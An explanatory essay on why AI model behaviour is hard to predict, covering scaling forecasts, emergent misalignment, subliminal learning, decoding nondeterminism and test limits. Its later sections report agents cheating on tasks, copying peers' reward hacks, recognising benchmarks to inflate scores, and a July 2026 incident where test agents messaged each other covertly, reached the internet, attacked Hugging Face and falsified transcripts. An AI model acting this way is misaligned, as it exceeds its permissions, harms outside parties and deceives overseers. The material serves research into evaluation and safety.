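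Marin, a project that builds open models, forecast the final error of its largest Delphi model, which has 25 billion weights and learned from 600 billion words and word fragments. Marin recorded the forecast in advance. It came within 0.2 per cent of the actual error, according to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, and took 300 times less computation than the training run. OpenAI had earlier successfully predicted GPT-4's final error on a collection of the company's own code, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It made the prediction shortly after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

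These forecasts depend on careful preparation. The 2020 study advised developers to increase the number of weights much faster than the amount of text, so developers trained several early large models on too little text. The 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that poorly chosen hyperparameters are the main reason small models give bad forecasts. When they tried only four combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they could not see a scaling law. With 256 combinations, they got an accurate one from models of 4 to 34 million weights.

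### What an average leaves out

A forecast of a model's average error can be accurate whether or not the model learns a particular skill, because most words in a text have nothing to do with that skill. Suppose a skill matters for one word in 10,000, and a model that acquires it gives those words a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.01. The error on each of them falls from about 4.6 to 0.69, but the average over all words falls by only 0.0004. If the average error is 2, a forecast that is off by 0.2 per cent is off by 0.004, which is ten times the change due to the skill.

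A model's average error still helps developers predict its abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data with the same average error have the same capabilities, even when their designs differ. A developer who has tested one model can therefore guess the abilities of another with the same data and error. This doesn't help with a model that reaches a lower error than any before it, because there is no earlier model with that error to test.

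### Sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model earns a point only if it gets all 20 steps of a task right. If it has the same chance of getting each step right and its errors are independent, its chance of earning the point is its accuracy on a single step raised to the 20th power.

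| Accuracy on each step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | About 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | About 12% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | About 82% |

Step accuracy rises by about the same amount from each row to the next, but success on the whole task rises by 11 percentage points and then by 70. Anyone who saw only the last column would think the model had suddenly acquired an ability. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth improvement when they plotted results using continuous measures, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist.

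On this argument, steady progress can look abrupt, which suggests that developers should measure the steps. They still have to predict how fast step accuracy will improve, and a small error there can make the forecast for the whole task badly wrong. A developer who expects a step accuracy of 0.95 will forecast 36 per cent success on the whole task, but if the true figure is 0.97, the model will succeed 54 per cent of the time. The developer also has to know what the steps are, which is easy for long addition but not for writing a persuasive letter. And a program that is 18/20 correct is of little use to a customer who needs a working one, so for many purposes the jump in the last column is what matters.

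When small models almost never succeed, there may be nothing to extrapolate from. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a programming test, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The company left out the 15 hardest problems, noting that very low success rates are difficult or impossible to estimate, and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on a test called hindsight neglect, which asks whether a bet was a sensible decision regardless of how it turned out, but GPT-4 did much better.

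Other researchers doubt that better measures remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that some abilities appear only once a model's average error falls below a threshold, even under continuous measures. It also argues that a continuous measure can improve when the model has learned nothing useful. Suppose a test has four options per question, and each option is correct equally often. One model always gives option A a probability of 1, while another gives every option 0.25. Neither has learned anything about the questions, but they get different Brier scores. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, so lower is better, and the first model averages 1.5 while the second averages 0.75. A smooth improvement from 1.5 to 0.75 would wrongly suggest that a model was getting better at answering the questions.

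### The luck of the seed

A third explanation is that some of the jumps are partly luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used hundreds of random seeds to train small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, most models either succeeded on most problems or failed on most. The share of models that succeeded rose gradually with size. If that share is 30 per cent at one size and 60 per cent at the next, a developer who trains one model of each size has a 42 per cent chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and may conclude that the increase in size produced the ability.

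They found the same split in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last attention layer and its output layer to random values and retraining it once with each of 80 seeds. When multiple-choice questions made up 10 per cent of the training data, some of the models learned to answer in the required format and others scored close to zero. The split remained when they used a continuous measure, so the scoring method alone cannot explain it. A model three times the size learned the format with every seed. Resetting two layers takes less compute than training from scratch, but it may not reproduce all the effects of a new seed.

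On broader measures, language models vary much less between seeds than the small image models in which the seed explained 41 per cent of the variance in disentanglement. *PolyPythias* (2025) trained 45 new language models, with nine seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights, and found that training was generally very similar across seeds, apart from some outliers. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average test scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 from three seeds of a model with three billion weights.

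Training runs with similar average results can still differ in detail. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different random seeds gave to each next word, in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. Late in training, the larger models became more alike, while the smaller ones did not. The models agreed more reliably about common words than about rare ones. A developer can therefore expect a second run to produce similar average results, but can be less sure how the model will handle an unusual skill or a rare subject. Companies seldom train their largest models twice, so they rarely measure these differences.

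### Forecasting test scores

Developers care more about scores on tests of reading, mathematics or programming than about next-word error, and recent studies disagree about how well developers can forecast those scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39 per cent) showed smooth, predictable improvement as next-word error fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend. The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the scores of one research group's models improved steadily while those of another's went up and down.

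Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more hopeful conclusion at Apple. They trained models with up to 17 billion weights and forecast accuracy directly from the amount of computation:

−log Q = A/C^α

Here Q is accuracy, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero, C is the amount of computation, and A and α are constants for each test. The researchers fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to forecast the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across twelve popular tests, the forecasts were off by about two percentage points on average. The error was 0.5 points on a science test and 5.6 points on a set of school mathematics problems.

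The two results are compatible. The Apple researchers used a consistent training recipe and a fixed ratio of text to weights, and they fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance. They were therefore forecasting how far a skill would improve once it had begun to show. Lourie, Hu and Cho included tasks on which the skill had not appeared or was getting worse. They also warned that their 39 per cent figure applies to current practice and that better methods might raise it.

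Developers can forecast some of a model's test scores from the early part of its training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used the first 80,000 training steps of one model, OLMo-3-7B, to forecast its test scores after 1.4 million steps. Forecasts based on next-word error or the amount of computation were typically off by nearly six percentage points, and measures tailored to each test reduced this to 2.4 points. These forecasts cover only the tests that someone has chosen, so even a perfect one would not reveal a behavior that nobody thought to test for.

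### Emergent misalignment

Two of the best-known surprises of this kind arise in fine-tuning, not in pretraining on unlabelled data. In fine-tuning, developers train a pretrained model further on a fairly small set of chosen examples.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with insecure code. The models learned to do this, but they also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some produced text about wanting to hurt people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model.

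In the study's first control, models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the effect also largely disappeared in a second control, when the study's researchers presented the insecure code as material for a security course. The code was nearly identical with and without this framing, so the effect seems to depend on the apparent intention to give users flawed code without telling them.

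The most widely quoted rate of misaligned answers, 20 per cent, is probably too high. It comes from eight questions that the researchers selected because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was only 6 per cent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives both figures and describes a larger replication with GPT-4o and twelve open models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned each open model on secure and on insecure code, with two random seeds, and compared how the two versions completed 240 sentences. To complete a sentence about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about hunting the person down with a gun.

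GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the twelve open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed it with both seeds. Three others showed it with one seed. The effect tended to appear late in fine-tuning. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before its other answers became measurably worse. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. However, developers can only stop at the right step if they are already testing for misalignment.

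The leading explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers makes it more likely to act like a malicious one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature in the affected models. Strengthening this feature made the models more misaligned, and weakening it made them less so. The study of pre-existing personas found a small set of directions linked to such characters in a model that had not yet been fine-tuned. Removing these directions from the model's representations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced rates of up to 45.4 per cent. Both studies changed the models' behaviour by altering their internal representations, which is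 stronger evidence than a correlation would be.

If this is right, pretraining supplies the characters and post-training selects among them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) traced features of this kind to web documents about villains and domination. Models fine-tuned on those documents did not reliably become misaligned, but models fine-tuned on questions and answers based on the same content did. Changing the pretraining text doesn't seem to offer much protection. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data, including one trained on extra text about well-behaved AI, and all four became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning.

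Insecure code is only one of many triggers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists studies that produced the effect with bad advice, reinforcement learning and even harmless-looking data. It also notes that the measured rate depends on the model, the data and the training set-up.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything else and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. This worked reliably with GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

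A simple example shows how numbers could carry a preference. Imagine a network with two weights, a and b, that both start at zero. Its preference for cats equals a, and the numbers it writes depend on a + b. One copy, the teacher, is trained to prefer cats, which raises a to 1 and leaves b at zero. A second copy, the student, starts from the same zeros and is trained only to match the teacher's numbers. This training raises both weights equally, until each is 0.5 and a + b is 1. The student now writes the same numbers as the teacher and has half its preference for cats. If the student had started from different random weights, the weight that affects its numbers might be tied to some other subject, and the preference would be less likely to transfer.

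Real models behave partly like this. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits how complex the addition can be. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers about its preferences. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in 1.0 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 22.0 per cent at rank 256. The rank-32 figure fell to 12.9 per cent when the researchers removed the standard instruction that had opened each conversation during training. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that it was a fragile product of LoRA.

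Subliminal learning does not strictly require the teacher and student models to share a starting point, but sharing one makes the effect much larger. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) produced the effect in Pythia-160M, a small open model, while training all of its weights. They compared each student, trained on numbers from a teacher biased towards a particular animal, with control students trained on an unbiased model's numbers. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of the students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, and those students typically gained 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order, 19 per cent of the students beat every control, typically by less than one point.

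Researchers have found part of the signal in the numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes work that traced it to a few places in the data where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Hiding those places from the student mostly removed the effect. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared just as often. These still transferred 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. A person checking the data for mentions of animals would find none in either case.

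The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, and a student picked up some of this skill from the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. This matters because companies often train new models on text from older ones.

### Forecasting the side effects of fine-tuning

Since these discoveries, researchers have tried to predict such effects before training. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Forecasters had to estimate whether a particular dataset would make one of these behaviours noticeably worse in a particular model. Leading language models did about as well as chance when they only read examples from the data. On a test set where the behaviour got noticeably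 worse in half the cases, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8 per cent of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0 per cent.

A more structured method did better. A language model rated how consistently and how broadly the dataset encouraged bad behaviour. A simple formula then combined these ratings with how often each kind of behaviour had appeared in other experiments and how the model behaved before fine-tuning. Given one case that went wrong and one that did not, the method rated the first as riskier about 80 per cent of the time, even for new datasets and for models stronger than those used to build it. But the researchers measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they removed suspicious examples from a real dataset, models usually answered those questions better but showed little improvement in open conversation.

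The size of an effect is also hard to predict. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a method that correctly predicted that a dataset would make a model favour pandas, even though searches for suspicious words and meanings found nothing. The method predicted a rate of 23.2 per cent, but the actual rate was 63.4 per cent.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three models to show more of one trait at a time and measured the side effects on 23 others. Training for cooperation, for example, made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts of the side effects had a correlation of about 0.35 with the results, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and 0 no relation. The best predictor was the side effects seen in other models trained on the same trait, with a correlation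 of 0.71. A developer could therefore try a dataset on a cheaper model first, although Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that a small model may show no sign of a problem that appears in a large one.

All of these methods estimate the chance of behaviour that someone has already listed. Before 2025, probably nobody would have listed a stated wish to take over the world as a possible result of training on insecure code.

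## Why is a finished model's behaviour still hard to predict?

A model's weights stop changing once training ends, so the same input and exactly the same arithmetic always produce the same probabilities for the next word. Training may have produced behaviours that nobody has looked for, but much of the remaining uncertainty arises during use. A program picks words partly by chance, rounding varies between computers, and people send requests that no tester has tried.

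### Picking words at random

The network supplies only probabilities, and a separate program picks each word. Chatbots usually pick at random, with a setting called the temperature, T, that controls how often they choose unlikely words. If the network gives word i the probability pᵢ, the program picks it with probability

qᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

Suppose a reply begins "The soup was", and the network gives "hot" a probability of 0.6, "cold" 0.3 and "spicy" 0.1. At a temperature of 1 the program uses these figures unchanged. At 0.5 it squares them and rescales, which gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always picks the most probable word, a method called greedy decoding.

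If every word of a 20-word reply offered the same three-way choice at a temperature of 1, two replies to the same question would match word for word less than once in five million tries. Most of those replies might still mean much the same thing. But if a model gives a dangerous answer once in a thousand tries, a tester who asks the question ten times will probably not see it.

Developers can remove this uncertainty by using greedy decoding or fixing the random seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software for running language models that accepts a seed with each request, so that even random picks are repeatable.

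### Rounding errors that change an answer

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, though in theory it should give the same one every time. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 plus 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

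A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every word, rounding as it goes. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much this rounding matters. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of graphics processor (GPU), two GPU counts and three batch sizes (the number of requests processed together).

The worst case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning, on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, so the best and worst set-ups must have differed by more than 17 points. The standard deviation of its answer length averaged about 9,200 tokens (words and word fragments). With 32-bit numbers, both standard deviations fell to zero.

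A test of thirty problems is noisy, and on a larger set of mathematics problems the same model's accuracy varied by only about one point. Accuracy also varied less for the two models that did not write out long reasoning, with standard deviations below two points even on the small test. Long reasoning contains more places where two possible next words are almost equally likely. At one of these places, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent on one set-up. On another, it gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. The first word that differed then became part of the input for every later word.

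Yuan and colleagues blamed the order in which a GPU's parallel calculations finish. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* quotes this explanation and shows that it is incomplete, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on a GPU a thousand times gives the same result each time. The main cause is the batch size, the number of requests processed together. With more requests, the program divides its sums differently, which changes the rounding. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. According to the blog post *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, the lab's researchers sent one request 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion weights and received 80 different replies, which all began with the same 102 tokens.

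Engineers can prevent this by making the program add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an improved version of this fix still took 61.5 per cent longer than the ordinary software, and LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to about 34 per cent. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method that also gives identical results on different types of GPU. Companies that don't use these fixes accept some unpredictability in return for speed.

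### Wording and unfamiliar requests

A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still answer differently when the prompt is reworded. The network receives the two wordings as different lists of numbers, and the next-word objective has no term that requires equal answers to equivalent questions. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* tested whether models would cheat in situations such as a chess game against a computer. OpenAI's o3 cheated most, often even when the instructions forbade it, but simple changes to the prompt altered the models' behaviour considerably. The study concluded that such tests are noisy and easy to game. If a model cheats in 2 per cent of runs with one wording and 20 per cent with another, more runs with the first wording will give a more precise estimate of the 2 per cent rate but won't reveal the 20 per cent rate.

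Testers cannot try every wording of a request. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ messages of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. So testers rely on the model treating similar requests similarly, which it usually does.

That assumption is weakest for requests unlike any in the test. The formulas x and x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) give the same results for 0, 1, 2 and 3, so testing those numbers can't tell them apart, but for 4 the first gives 4 and the second gives 28. Neural networks are rarely this erratic, but a change in their input can look minor and still cause errors. The factory detectors that Kauffmann and colleagues studied missed far more defects after a software update that only made the pictures smoother.

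### Agents that change their own inputs

An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools such as a web browser and receiving the results as new input. A mistake in one step can therefore affect all the later ones. If each step independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of going seriously wrong, a run of 1,000 steps would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one such error. Real steps are not independent, because an agent may notice an error and correct it, or treat it as a fact and build on it.

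The input that affects a model's behaviour can also come from other agents. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94 per cent of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. In some experiments, Vaid changed only the label on the teammate's work. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled accepted, but most also copied one labelled rejected.

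The effect carried over to new problems. Among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again when they had no teammates' work to look at, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A cheating rate measured on single agents could therefore be badly wrong for the same model in a team.

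Testers can imitate longer runs by chaining tasks together, as *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) did with 13 models. But a planned chain doesn't include teammates the agent was never meant to have.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models to decide what safeguards they would need. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability.

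Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and found a way to leave each other messages. They also reached the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release did most of this.

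Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. VandeHei and Allen quote one that continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

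The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. They had already worked out how to produce the right flags by cheating, but they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also check how they got the flags. OpenAI names the search for solutions online as a main cause of the incident. METR concluded that the agents attacking Hugging Face were trying mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, and less to steal answers.

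The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They could use these to reconstruct the order of the main events, how the agents divided up the work, and the reasons the agents gave for joining. But the data left out a small part of the agents' communication, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators checked. The investigators also could not say why many agents stopped early on 12 July.

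There had been warning signs. An agent left a message for others during a training run on 12 May, and later that month an OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these signs were. OpenAI later found in its records that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. A forecaster with this information could reasonably have expected more of this behaviour, though probably not an attack on that company.

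### Limits of principle and limits of practice

Some people explain such surprises with Rice's theorem, from 1953. It states that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's results have a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints a swear word. You could then take any program P and write a new one that runs P silently and then prints a swear word. The new program prints the word if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing had proved impossible in 1936.

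The theorem covers all programs, including ones that may run forever, and has little bearing on a particular neural network. A language model with a maximum input length has a finite number of possible inputs, and the calculation for each next word always finishes, so a computer could in principle try every input and check the results. That makes the question decidable, but at realistic input lengths the computer would never finish.

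Better methods split the problem into cases. In a network with ReLU units, each unit either passes a number on or replaces it with zero. Once we know what each unit does, the calculation is linear and easy to check. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification programs can rule out many of these at once. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used one called Reluplex to prove properties of networks of about this size that were built to help aircraft avoid collisions.

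Checking whether a ReLU network can ever produce a given output is NP-complete in general, so a fast method for every case would also solve a large family of hard problems quickly. The difficulty arises because a network can imitate logic. If x and y are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Such pieces can be combined into a network whose output is 1 exactly when its inputs solve a large logical puzzle. Checking whether the output can ever be 1 then means finding out whether the puzzle has a solution.

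NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many real networks may be easier to verify. Language models pose a more basic problem, because a verification program needs a precise definition of what to rule out, and nobody has one for "harmful advice". Agents are also difficult to verify because their behaviour depends on websites and people outside the network. If an agent can write and run its own programs, Rice's theorem becomes relevant again, at least if the agent's memory has no fixed limit.

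Running a model is almost the only way to know the exact words of its reply to a new request, since nobody has a general shortcut that takes less computation. With random sampling, a single run gives only one of the possible replies. But a much smaller model can often predict whether the reply will be correct or whether it will be a refusal. A proof can also cover inputs that nobody has run. For example, if a network's score is 2a − b, and a and b always lie between 0 and 1, the score can never exceed 2.

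### What a clean test proves

Developers can run a model as often as they like before releasing it, so they can estimate how often it fails. Suppose a model completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

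A model that fails more than about 0.1 per cent of the time has less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 test trials without a failure. Passing such a test therefore suggests that the failure rate is no higher than that. But if people use the model 10 million times a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent means 10,000 failures daily. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day with the same confidence, the developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

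The trials must also be independent. A tester might reach 3,000 trials by sending 150 requests 20 times each. If failures depend almost entirely on the request rather than on chance, the test effectively covers only 150 cases, and the bound is about 2 per cent.

The bound also applies only to the kind of use that the test represents. Suppose 1 per cent of users write in Welsh, the model fails half of their requests, and all 3,000 trials were in English. The model could pass every trial and still fail 50,000 times a day. People who want a model to fail are even less like a random sample. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a security startup, includes a competition from November 2026 in which people tried to make 24 models break their rules. The most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, broke its rules in 0.3 per cent of attempts. If attempts were independent,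 an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

A model might also recognise that it is being tested. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them, which inflated its score. If a model behaved well whenever it recognised a safety test, it could pass 3,000 trials or 30 million, and testers would learn nothing about its behaviour elsewhere. Testers can make recognition less likely by closely copying real requests, but they can't easily prove that they have succeeded.

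### Estimating failures too rare to see

A tester can sometimes work out how likely a rare output is without waiting for it to appear, because the network's word probabilities give the probability of any particular reply. If each word of a ten-word reply has a probability of 0.1, the whole reply has a probability of one in ten billion. A tester can calculate this in moments, but would have to generate about ten billion random replies to see it once. The probability of a harmful answer is harder to calculate, because the answer can take many forms and a model that reasons first can reach it through many lines of reasoning.

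In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each request was to produce a bad reply, then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they included more requests. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of about 1.5 in 100 million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has about 6 in a million. The negative natural logarithm of the probability has fallen by a third, from 18 to 12. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 100,000 will produce a bad reply about 0.5 per cent of the time. The researchers' forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, but such forecasts assume that later requests are of the same kind as earlier ones.

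Another approach, importance sampling, concentrates on the inputs most likely to cause the failure and then corrects for how rare they are. It depends on knowing which inputs those are. Suppose a failure can occur only in questions about drug doses, which make up one request in a thousand. If 3,000 such questions produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent of those questions, or one in a million of all requests. Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods of this kind on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, and importance sampling did best.

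Some kinds of misbehaviour currently happen often enough to measure directly. In December 2026, Gray Swan published how often agents built on 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was still using. The figures below for Claude and the two least reliable models come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same tests.

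| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The gaps at the extremes are too large to be luck, so the choice of model clearly affects the risk. The averages are less useful for predicting behaviour in a particular company. An agent that cheated in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8 per cent, but a company whose work resembled that one scenario could expect far more cheating than the average. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, which reduces the effect of chance but adds no new situations. The choice of tasks can greatly change how often a model cheats. MIRI cites a METR finding that Claude Opus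 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks.

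## Is unsupervised learning harder to explain than supervised learning?

The AI systems that people most often call inexplicable are very large, very deep and trained mainly without labels. Any of these traits could make them hard to explain, so a fair comparison has to hold size and depth constant and vary only whether the system is trained with labels.

### Simple and deep models, with and without labels

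Principal component analysis (PCA) is a century-old method that compresses data without labels. It replaces many measurements with a few weighted sums, choosing the weights so that the first sum varies as much as possible from one item to the next. In symbols, it finds the list of weights w that maximises

wᵀΣw, subject to ‖w‖ = 1

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the measurements. Each later sum captures as much as possible of the remaining variation.

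Suppose a school rescales its students' marks in mathematics (m) and physics (p) to a variance of 1 each, and the two sets of marks have a correlation of 0.8. The first sum is then (m + p)/√2, and its variance of 1.8 is 90 per cent of the total of 2. A teacher can easily see how the method treats any student. A linear model trained on labelled data is just as easy to follow. For example, if the school also has its former students' university marks, it might find that 0.5m + 0.3p best predicts them.

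One difference is that the label gives the second sum a meaning. The teacher could call the first sum "general ability" or "time spent on homework", and couldn't tell from the marks which name is right.

| | With labels | Without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | A linear model predicts university marks. People can read its weights, and its output has a name. | PCA summarises school marks. People can read its weights but have to name its output. |
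| Deep network | An image classifier picks one of 1,000 named classes. Nobody can read its method from its weights. | A self-supervised image model returns hundreds of unnamed numbers. Nobody can read its method from its weights. |

Depth matters more than labels in this table. Labels make the solution more definite in some cases but not in others. If the two school marks were uncorrelated, every direction would have the same variance, so PCA would have no unique answer, while the labelled model would still have a single best pair of weights. But if every student had the same mark in both subjects, many pairs of weights would fit the labelled model equally well, since 0.5m + 0.3p and 0.8m would make identical predictions. PCA would have a unique answer in that case.

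### What labels add

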